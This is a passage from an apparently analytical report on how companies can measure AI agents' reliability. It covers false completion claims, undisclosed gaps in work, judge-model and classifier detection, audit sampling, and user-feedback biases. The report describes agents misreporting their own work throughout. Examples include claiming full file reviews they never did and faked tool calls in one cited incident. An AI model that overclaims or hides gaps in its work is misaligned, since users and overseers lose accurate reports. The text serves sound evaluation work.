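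Two of the four agent designs, which Advani had to leave out, wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". A status field that always reads "success" is no help in telling whether a task succeeded. A company can easily check whether its own agent has ever reported a failure.

### Partial work and undisclosed gaps

An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. Suppose a customer asks for refunds on an outbound and a return ticket. The agent refunds only the outbound ticket and writes "I've refunded your outbound ticket" without mentioning the return ticket. In the example's table, this case belongs with the 300 failures in which the agent made no clear claim about the whole task. The company should count such undisclosed gaps separately, because adding them to the false claims would mix true statements with false ones, and leaving them out would reward an agent for careful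 phrasing.

The best evidence on undisclosed gaps comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, which introduced a test called OverclaimBench. In the test, 12 models did five kinds of file review, such as auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each model did each review 20 times, except for three reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files fitted within each proprietary model's context window. The instructions didn't encourage the agents to cut corners, and the agents had to state how they had scoped the review.

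The researchers could then compare each report with the tool calls. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent, which is a very lenient standard. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. A judge model sorted these incomplete reviews by what the agent had told the user.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
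|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |

The study calls a report misleading if it claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews had misleading reports. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

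The undisclosed gaps could be subtle. Before the release of a payments service, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a module does not require reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. Its report missed two of the four defects the researchers planted, including one in a file the agent had not opened.

Counting reports that don't mention the gap changes which model looks worse. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok left the gap unmentioned in a further 65.9%, which Opus 5 never did. If both kinds of report count as misleading, the rate is 76% for Grok and 59% for Opus 5.

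Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The misses depended largely on which lines the agents had received, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Readers of those reports at least know that someone has to check the remaining files.

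In 17.8% of the runs that met the lenient standard by opening every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Under a stricter standard, more reviews would have counted as incomplete.

The researchers built the tasks to bring out this behaviour, and they acknowledge that smaller collections of files did not do so reliably, so the 80.4% figure should not be used as a forecast for agents in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The test does show that leading models of 2026 misreport long, dull but feasible work without being pressed to.

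In a further experiment, using helper agents raised or lowered the rate of misleading reports depending on the denominator. The study added another 1,200 runs of six of the models, requiring them to hand parts of the review to helpers in half of the runs and forbidding it in the other half. With helpers, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the study concludes that delegation does not make agents more honest. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the number of misleading ones fell from 276 to 183. As a share of all 600 reports in each half, misleading reports made up 46% without helpers and 31% with them.

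### What the model providers measure

Providers now check for false completion claims before they release a model, by different methods. OpenAI took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol continue them, and used a judge model to look for several kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI predicts about 30% less "misrepresenting work completion" from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5.

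This evidence is encouraging but not very firm. OpenAI tested several categories at a loose threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The typical estimate from its simulation of GPT-5.5 was off by a factor of 1.5 when compared with GPT-5.5's actual traffic. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of this error, but probably not all.

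OpenAI grades bad behaviour by its internal coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4. It gives "overclaiming success" as an example of behaviour that is most often low in severity. Its published comparison concentrates on level 3, which includes deleting cloud data without approval. This ranking makes sense for a provider that worries about deleted data and leaked passwords, but overclaiming success may be the most expensive problem for a company whose agent announces refunds.

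Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, is based partly on automated behavioural tests and states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". The June *System Card* (2026) for their predecessors, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, included a test of whether the model summarises its own code honestly. Its examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers include a case in which Claude falsely said that it had tested its work from end to end. In a commentary on the June card, the company Digital Applied (2026) gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, though both figures are second-hand.

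If the 4.6% figure is right, the rate depends heavily on the task, since Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. Summarising code the model has just written is a much shorter job than reading 519 documents, and there is less to leave out. A deployer can't expect either the provider's or the researchers' figure to hold for refunds.

### Why agents might report work they have not done

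The causes of false completion claims remain uncertain. The OverclaimBench paper suggests that training may reward a convincing report whether or not the work is complete. If a human or automated grader can't see that the agent skipped 85 files, a claim of full coverage may earn a higher grade than an honest admission. The paper notes that OpenAI blamed a similar mechanism for false claims by o3, one of its 2025 models, but its own experiments did not test this explanation.

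They also suggest that the training tasks may have been too easy. An agent that always did the work it reported would have had no chance to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying it had finished. The difference would appear only later, when the agent was given work tedious enough to skip.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents make more false claims on harder tasks. OverclaimBench cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, however, Advani found that false claims fell from 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. The two findings may be compatible, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, so the number of false claims can rise even if they make up a smaller share of failures.

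A third possibility is that a model recognises familiar material and reports what should be there. OverclaimBench gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, and some of the model's reports restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that every step was justified. Similarly, Advani noticed that Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

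A company can learn something about its own agent without settling these questions if it sorts the agent's false claims by the last result the refund tool returned. If most of the 600 followed "awaiting approval", the cause may simply be an ambiguous tool message. If the agent made most of them without calling the refund tool at all, a clearer message will not help.

### Why judge models miss false claims

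Advani tested whether five judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could pick out false claims by reading 295 τ²-bench trajectories. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.0.

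Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani hid the agent's last message. GPT-4o never scored above 0.55. Asking the judges to use a checklist or review the conversation turn by turn made little difference. Even when Advani gave three of the judges the benchmark's own definition of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken, the best score was 0.63.

Advani's explanation is that the judges give too much weight to confident language. Three of the judges rated tasks that ended with a phrase like "has been processed" as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded. All the judges rated honest failures as more suspicious than false claims. A company that uses such a judge to compare two agents could therefore prefer the one that hides its failures. Current models may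 well do better than these judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, but a company should test that on its own tasks before relying on them.

Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained to count words and pairs of words in the trajectory and learn which combinations go with false claims. It takes about a millisecond per task on an ordinary processor. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all false claims that it finds.

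| Share of tasks flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best judge found 13% of the false claims when it flagged 10% of tasks. Advani reports a precision of 58% for it, but this isn't directly comparable with the classifier's 50%. The reported figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test cases were false claims, compared with 7% of the classifier's. If the judge had been tested on the classifier's mix of cases, only about one in nine of its flags would have been right.

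The classifier's figures are probably too optimistic as well. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, and 0.83 when they did not. The recall and precision in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.9 or more, so they seem to come from the test with shared tasks. A company will probably catch less than 72% of false claims when its customers request tasks that weren't in the training data.

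Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier in AppWorld, against 0.54 for the best judge. Neither number is much use for monitoring, because the test compared false claims with admitted failures and included no successes. Those two groups can be told apart by reading the status that the agent wrote.

The classifier also performs worse on conversations that differ from its training data. It scored at most 0.71 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the other way round. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised a linear version to 0.83 but made a version based on decision trees worse. A classifier trained on conversations from 2024 models scored 0.73 at best on conversations from the newer models. Because the classifier works by recognising wording, an update that changes how the agent writes could suddenly make it unreliable.

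### Linking each claim to evidence

Advani and OverclaimBench both used judge models, with very different results. Advani's judges had to work out from a conversation whether the task had succeeded. In OverclaimBench, a program listed the files the agent had opened. The judge received that list with the agent's report and only had to decide what the report claimed. It judged all 774 incomplete reviews eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed complete coverage or merely left the gap unmentioned. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, but deciding what a report claims is plainly easier than working out whether a task succeeded.

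A customer-service company can divide the work in the same way. A language model splits the agent's final message into separate claims, and a program looks for the evidence each claim needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "I've refunded £180 to your card" | A completed refund of £180 to that card, made by the agent |
| "I've asked our team to approve the refund" | A request in the approval queue with this task's identifier |
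| "I checked the fare rules" | A tool result that contains the rules for that ticket |
| "I'll email you tomorrow" | A scheduled email, or software that will restart the agent |

The last row concerns a promise, which a customer may take as seriously as a completed action. OpenAI tests separately for agents that offer to keep working or report back later when they cannot do either.

The program then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence. The last two need separate counts because a claim without evidence may still be true. If the agent says it checked the fare rules and the trajectory contains no such lookup, the claim is false. But when the agent says a hotel agreed to hold a room, the evidence may be in an email system the program can't search, so someone has to call the hotel to check.

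To find undisclosed gaps, the program works in the opposite direction, starting from the success conditions that the company wrote down before the task began and finding those that were not met. The language model then checks whether the final message mentions them. In the example with two tickets, this check would reveal the missing return refund, even though every sentence the agent wrote was true.

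A test run supports a coding agent's claim that the tests pass only if it came after the last edit. An agent may run the tests, see them pass, edit the code again and then report that the tests pass. The output also has to come from the test program, because an agent can write "225 tests passed" into a file without running anything.

For the same reason, the software that runs the tools should write the log somewhere the agent can't change it. The OverclaimBench paper cites METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to fake tool calls, but a separate log takes little effort and also protects the record from bugs.

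### An audit of 8,600 claims

If a program can look up every refund, the company should check all 8,600 completion claims rather than a sample. But some claims, like the one about the hotel room, need a person to check them. Suppose for simplicity that all 8,600 do, and that the staff can check 1,260 a month.

They could first use a classifier like Advani's to flag the most suspicious 10% of claims, or 860. They check all of these and find that 430 are false, a precision of 50%, as in Advani's results. They then check 400 claims drawn at random from the 7,740 unflagged ones and find that 9 are false.

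The 9 stand for many more. Each claim in the random sample represents about 19 unflagged ones, so the estimate is

false claims = 430 + (9 / 400) × 7,740 ≈ 604

or 7.0% of the 8,600 claims. The true number in the example is 600.

The flagged claims add no sampling error, because the staff checked every one. All the uncertainty comes from the 9 in 400, which is 2.25%. Its standard error is √(0.0225 × 0.9775 / 400), or 0.74 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.45 points. Applied to 7,740 claims, this is about 112 claims, or 1.3 points of the total of 8,600. The company can therefore report a rate of 7.0%, give or take 1.3 points. (With as few as 9 cases this formula is only approximate. An exact method gives a lopsided range of about 5.9% to 8.8%.)

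The staff could instead have spent the month checking 1,260 claims drawn at random from all 8,600.

| | Flagged claims plus a random sample | Random sample only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims checked | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Estimated rate | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 95% margin | ±1.3 points | ±1.4 points |
| False claims found | 439 | about 88 |

For measurement, the random sample is about as good as the combined audit and much simpler. But the combined audit finds 439 customers whose problem the company can now fix, while the random sample finds about 88. The combined audit misses roughly 160 and the random sample roughly 510.

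In the first month the company may have to rely on the random sample, because it has no data to train a classifier. The sample also provides that training data. Its 88 false claims are close to the 100 examples Advani used to adapt a classifier to a new domain. But that classifier had already been trained on another domain, so a company starting from nothing may need several months of samples.

The staff deliberately looked where they expected trouble, so the agent's error rate is neither the 50% of flagged claims that were false nor 439 out of 1,260, or 35%. The company also needs to keep the 400 random checks after the classifier seems to work. Suppose that an update changes the agent's wording, and next month the staff find 300 false claims among the flagged ones and 20 in the random sample. Counting only the flagged claims would suggest a 30% improvement. The full estimate is 300 + (20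 / 400) × 7,740, or 687, and the classifier has got worse at finding false claims.

The random sample needs the most careful checking because each mistake in it counts about 19 times in the estimate. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the true claims they see, the estimate will be about 80 false claims too high. A second person should check every sampled claim judged false and a few of those judged true. Mixing the 400 sampled claims with the 860 flagged ones before review also helps, because reviewers then don't know which claims the classifier flagged.

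## Learning from users' corrections, ratings and silence

A company's staff can check only some of an agent's claims, but most customers eventually find out whether their money arrived. Some of them show it by rating the agent, complaining, correcting it, redoing its work or going elsewhere. These signals cost little to collect, but they come from a minority of users and don't cover failures that users haven't noticed.

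### Ratings and short surveys

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how one user felt about one reply, and few users give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of users' experience with AI assistants, also found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare in a random sample of 400,000 turns.

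According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. Ratings also depend on what the user believes at the time. A customer who has just read that her refund has gone through may well click thumbs-up, even if it hasn't. Conversely, a developer who doesn't understand a correct answer can get frustrated and rate it poorly.

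A short survey after the conversation reaches people who would never click a feedback button, but it annoys others. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. Because different people respond to surveys and buttons, a company that replaces one with the other may see its score change even if the agent hasn't changed.

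Survey timing matters a great deal when an agent makes false claims. If the company in the example surveyed its customers as each conversation ended, the 600 who had received a false completion claim would probably say they had got what they wanted. The survey would miss a third of the failures even if everyone replied honestly. The company would do better to wait until the refund is due and ask "Has the £180 reached your card?", which the customer can check.

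*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies four barriers to useful feedback, based on interviews with 16 regular users of chat assistants. The barriers concern checking an answer, common ground with the assistant, communicating the problem and giving enough information. The researchers then built a chat interface with six aids to overcome these barriers. The 20 people who tried both it and ChatGPT gave more and better feedback with the aids. That is encouraging, but a customer waiting for a refund may be less willing to give feedback than study participants, who agreed to spend time on the task.

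### Complaints and pushback

Pushback is more informative than a rating because the user often explains what went wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of pushback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. Pushback comes from users who have noticed a problem and think the assistant can still fix it. In the paper's 109 hand-labelled conversations, feedback was common in later messages and praise was rare. Some users in the wider collection praised the assistant for carrying out harmful requests, so praise isn't always a sign of good work.

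Criticism can be hard to tell from an ordinary next step. A user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" may be pointing out an omission or may have only just thought of the label. Tone is also a poor guide. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of developers' messages, and it found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. The model at first rated pasted error messages as angry, so they added a step to remove pasted text. On 150 messages drawn equally from the positive, neutral and negative groups, the model's final labels matched human labels 75% of the time.

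Tests of such detectors can also be too easy. In a study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 69% of the feedback in short extracts that all contained some. In complete conversations it found only 36%, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. A newer model should do better, but a company still needs to test it on complete conversations.

Some dissatisfied users never complain. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that looked for dissatisfaction in what users wrote, using conversations in which the users had also reported whether they were dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction accounted for 17.8% of the labels, which is also what guessing would score on the paper's measure; perfect detection would score 100%. The best English-language result was about 33%, so the users' words contained some clues, but not many.

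A complaint directly to the company can reveal a failure that wasn't visible when the conversation ended, such as a refund that never arrived. But the customer has to notice the failure, remember what the agent promised and decide that the money is worth a phone call. A missing £180 will therefore produce more complaints than a missing £3, even if the smaller error is far more common. Customers also complain when the agent was right, for example because they dislike the fare rules.

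### Undoing, redoing and leaving

A user who reverses or repeats the agent's work gives feedback without writing any. Developers can do this more easily than airline customers, who can't edit the booking system. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove. But people also undo work because they have changed their minds, and a customer who gives up on the agent and rebooks by telephone may look like a new customer.

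How quickly a user replies may also indicate dissatisfaction. *UXBench* treats a rapid follow-up as a sign that the user skimmed the answer and was unhappy with it. It bases its time limits on what happened before users clicked "dislike", and a language model checks each case. However, users can also reply quickly because the answer was short and clear. And because the time limits are based on people who click "dislike", they may not reflect the habits of people who don't.

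A user's failure to return is the hardest signal to interpret. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks, with a correlation of 0.15. A customer who asked for a refund and never comes back may be angry or may have no more bookings to cancel.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often users stay silent after a failure. A language model labeled 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and identified a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the user's reaction revealed the failure, and 9% were mixed.

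The 79% needs care because in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message, and so never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But every one of these conversations also had a single user message, so the test can't show whether users would have objected to those failures. The conversations were also with chatbots, and a customer whose refund is missing has a stronger reason to complain than someone who asked a chatbot for a poem and got a mediocre one.

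### A study of 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues studied agents at work by examining developers' pushback. They collected 14,789 sessions whose logs developers had published with their code and added 5,785 from the SWE-chat collection, covering 1,639 software projects in total. They define an episode as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. They found and labelled the episodes in four steps.

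1. **Extraction.** GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only beside an instruction in turn 3. The software shortened long messages from the agent but kept the developer's in full. The model had to support every episode with quotations and turn numbers, and it produced 29,896 episodes.
2. **Filtering.** The same model then read each record and judged whether the quotations supported it. This pass kept 16,118 episodes, or 54%.
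3. **Human checks.** Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records, chosen at random, and judged 93% to be real breakdowns (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). Annotators also read 30 sessions to look for missed episodes. They gave an average score of 1.77, where 2 meant that the model had missed nothing and 0 that it had missed valid episodes.
4. **Labelling.** GPT-5.4 labelled the kind of breakdown, its cause, the damage and how it ended. Compared with 100 records that people had labelled, it was right about the kind in 84% of cases and about the cause in 72%.

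Seven kinds of breakdown accounted for nearly all the episodes. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes had more than one label.

| Kind of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
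| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Confirmed that a feature worked, which then failed because a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in files that it said did not exist |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the slide format when asked why one slide was in landscape |
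| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | Joined two commands with a symbol that the system did not accept |

Misreported work accounts for 22.58% of episodes, or about 3,640. That is 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. The true number of false reports is probably higher, because the study could include only those that a developer objected to. Neither the percentage nor the rate per 100 sessions is the proportion of tasks that an agent falsely claimed to have finished.

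Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share that involved misreported work rose. That share can rise even if agents misreport their work less often. Suppose that 1,000 user messages once produced 100 episodes, 20 of them about misreported work, and now produce 60, 15 of them about misreported work. The share has risen from 20% to 25%, but the number of episodes about misreported work has fallen by a quarter.

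Part of the rise may also come from a shift from running agents in code editors to running them from the command line. Command-line sessions were more common in the later months, and misreported work made up 26.66% of command-line episodes, compared with 20.36% of editor episodes. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share of misreported work rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The growth in broken instructions was significant in each setting, so it is firmer evidence of a real change.

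In 90.67% of episodes, the conversation didn't show whether the problem was fixed. Many of these problems may have been fixed, because developers are more likely to mention a failure than to confirm a success. Where the outcome was visible, in 91.49% of cases the agent made the correction after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so without prompting. The 2.99% doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves, because an agent that notices its own mistake before the developer does often leaves the developer nothing to object to, and the case never enters the data.

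Errors that developers fix without telling the agent are missing too, and Tang and colleagues warn that some kinds are more likely to be missing than others. A developer can fix a small coding mistake in seconds, but will probably object if the agent ignores an instruction for the third time. The table may therefore overstate how much more common broken instructions are than faulty code, and faulty code may even be the more common of the two.

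### Building and checking a similar pipeline

A customer-service company could use much the same method to find complaints in its conversations. The company would need the second pass, because the extraction model produced many unsupported episodes even though it was instructed to prefer a short, reliable list. Tang and colleagues sorted the rejected episodes by what was wrong with them.

| Why the second pass rejected the episode | Share of rejected episodes |
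|---|---:|
| The agent seemed not to have done the work, but the chat log may have left out its actions | 35.68% |
| The model thought the agent had misread the developer, who had not objected | 19.60% |
| The agent did something extra, and the developer did not object | 14.97% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 12.96% |
| The claim depended on facts about the project that were not in the record | 8.70% |
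| The model disliked the agent's way of working, but the developer had not complained about it | 4.25% |
| The quotations did not support the description | 3.46% |
| The model mistook a shortened message for missing work | 0.38% |

More than half of the rejected episodes involved something missing from the record. The refund company can prevent many of these by giving the model the list of tool calls along with the conversation. Without that list, the model may report that the agent never issued a refund when the payment system shows that it did. Most of the rest came from the model applying its own idea of good behaviour. To prevent those, the company can require the model to quote the customer's objection and have a program check that the quotation appears in the conversation.

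Describing the likely mistakes in the instructions for the second pass also helps. When Tang and colleagues removed their eight descriptions, the share of episodes that passed rose from 56% to 74% in a test sample. They read 30 of the extra episodes, and 27 were false. The choice of model seems to matter less. On 500 sessions, the full pipeline produced 340 episodes with GPT-5.4 and 362 with Claude Opus 4.8, and the mix of kinds was similar.

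The company should first read about 100 extracted complaints and sort the false ones by cause, as Tang and colleagues did, because its mistakes may differ from the ones they found. After it writes the second set of instructions, two people can independently check a new random sample of 200 complaints that passed.

The number of missed complaints is harder to estimate. Thirty sessions may have been enough for a rough check on coding agents, but only about 9% of customers in the refund example complain, so 30 random conversations would contain two or three complaints. The company would have to read about 1,000 conversations to find 90 complaints. It should sample from all conversations, including those in which the model found no complaint.

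### Why complaints understate failure

Even a perfect detector would find only the customers who complained. Suppose 40% of customers whose task failed complain in some way, and 2% of customers whose task succeeded also complain.

| | Complained | Did not complain | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Goal achieved** | 164 | 8,036 | 8,200 |
| **Goal not achieved** | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 |
| **Total** | 884 | 9,116 | 10,000 |

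Counting each of the 884 complaints as a failure gives a failure rate of 8.8%, less than half the true rate of 18%. Of the complaints, 164 are about tasks that succeeded, so staff would be looking for a failure that didn't happen in nearly one case in five. Another 1,080 customers have a failed task and say nothing, which is more than the total number of complaints.

Complaints can also mislead about which failures matter. Customers who know that the agent failed probably complain more often than those who believe it succeeded. Suppose that the 720 complaints about failed tasks come from 55% of the 900 customers with an honest failure (495), 20% of the 600 who received a false completion claim (120) and 35% of the 300 who received no clear claim (105). False completion claims would then account for a third of the failed tasks but only a sixth of the complaints about failed tasks.

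An update could even reduce complaints by making the agent less honest. If it turned 300 of the honest failures into false completion claims, the complaint rate among those customers would fall from 55% to 20%. Total complaints would drop by 105, or 12%, without any more customers receiving refunds.

If the company knew how often each group complains, it could correct the total with the formula for a judge model, using complaints in place of the judge's verdicts. That gives a failure rate of (0.0884 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 18%. But the company can't learn the 40% and the 2% from complaints alone. If it wrongly assumed that 60% of customers with a failed task complain, it would get a failure rate of 11.8%.

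Ratings pose the same problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports a simulation that used chatbot answers GPT-4 had already scored. The scores were hidden, and simulated users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Although 62% of the answers were good, only 26% of the ratings were positive. Adjusting for how often each topic was rated raised the estimate to just 38%. Ratings alone can't determine the quality of the answers on a topic, because they provide two numbers (how many users responded and how many were positive) that depend on three unknowns: the quality, and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

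Morandi and Viswanathan got closer by adding rough assumptions about the response rates, which gave an estimate of 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. But the assumptions fitted the simulation rather well, because they centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range that the simulation used. A company that has to guess its customers' response rates may guess less accurately.

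### Contacting a random sample

The company can learn about the silent customers by contacting some of them. It draws 1,000 tasks at random from all 10,000. Once each refund is due, it asks the customer whether the money has arrived. On average, the sample contains 88 customers who complained and 912 who did not.

Many users won't reply, and those who do may again be unusual. Suppose 60% of the users who complained reply, but only 25% of the others do.

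| | In the sample | Replied | Reported a failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Complained** | 88 | 53 | 43 |
| **Did not complain** | 912 | 228 | 27 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 281 | 70 |

Of the 281 people who replied, 70 reported a failure, which is 25%. This is too high because customers who complained are 19% of the replies but only 8.8% of all customers. The company can correct for this by calculating the failure rate in each group and weighting it by the group's true size:

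failure rate = 0.0884 × (43 / 53) + 0.9116 × (27 / 228) ≈ 18%

The 95% margin is about 4 percentage points either way, nearly all of it from the 27 failures among customers who had not complained.

The same idea works with more than one characteristic. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of researchers, compares the people who replied with everyone contacted by field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier use of AI. It uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to reply, then gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't reply. The refund company could use the size of the refund, the type of task and what the agent claimed, all of which it knows for every customer.

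This correction assumes that customers with similar records are no more likely to reply if their task failed than if it succeeded. If the reply rate among silent customers were 35% after a failed task and 25% after a successful one, the corrected estimate would be about 22%. To test the assumption, the company could phone a random 100 of the people who did not reply and compare their answers with those of the people who did.

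The company can avoid the problem for refunds by running a state check on all 1,000 tasks. It can then ask users only about tasks that leave no record in any system.

The company can also use the sample to estimate the missing complaint rates. The sample should contain about 180 failed tasks, and if 72 of those customers complained, the complaint rate after failure is 40%. If 16 of the 820 customers with successful tasks complained, the rate after success is 2%. With these rates in the formula, the company can make a rough monthly estimate of failures from its ordinary complaint count. As with a judge model's error rates, it needs to measure these rates again after an update that changes what the agent tells customers.

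## Measuring necessary and unnecessary interruptions

Customers complain or answer surveys after the agent has acted. An agent that asks a question before acting may prevent an error, but the question takes up someone's attention, and people who get too many questions may stop reading them. A company therefore needs to count both the questions that made no difference and the errors that a question would have prevented.

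### Questions, approval requests and stops

An agent asks a question when it lacks information, such as which of two bookings a customer wants to cancel. It requests approval when it has chosen an action and needs permission, for instance to pay a refund above £500. A user can also stop the agent while it is working. A combined count of all three as "interruptions" is hard to interpret because a rise in any of them can be good or bad.

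| Event | Why a rise may be good | Why a rise may be bad |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks a question | It asks about gaps that it used to fill by guessing | It asks for facts that it could look up or that the user has already given |
| The agent requests approval | The company has given it more important work | It requests permission for harmless actions, and people approve without reading |
| The user stops the agent | Users watch the work and step in before any damage | The agent goes wrong more often or takes too long |

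Company policy requires some interruptions, such as checking a customer's identity. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) excludes these when counting an agent's questions. A language model classified the messages and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Deployers should also count required questions separately, because the way to fix a pointless one is to change the policy.

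### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study has data on all three events. It compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had run, and used Claude to classify 500,000 sessions by task complexity.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% later. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

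That is plausible, but the figures may have other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may only have been adjusting a setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. Not every stop is a complaint, either. Users most often stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of stops came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help.

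Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can partly recognise its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, which a count of questions can't show.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that people had stopped paying attention, but the higher success rate suggests otherwise. However, Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and these users work for the company that makes Claude.

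The fall is consistent with the rise in stops among customers because the fall is measured per session and the rise per turn. For example, a 60-turn session with stops in 5% of turns has three stops, while a 30-turn session with stops in 9% of turns has 2.7.

All these sessions come from one product used mostly for programming, where people can test the work before releasing it. In the open-source coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The agents in those open-source sessions rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

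### Approval fatigue

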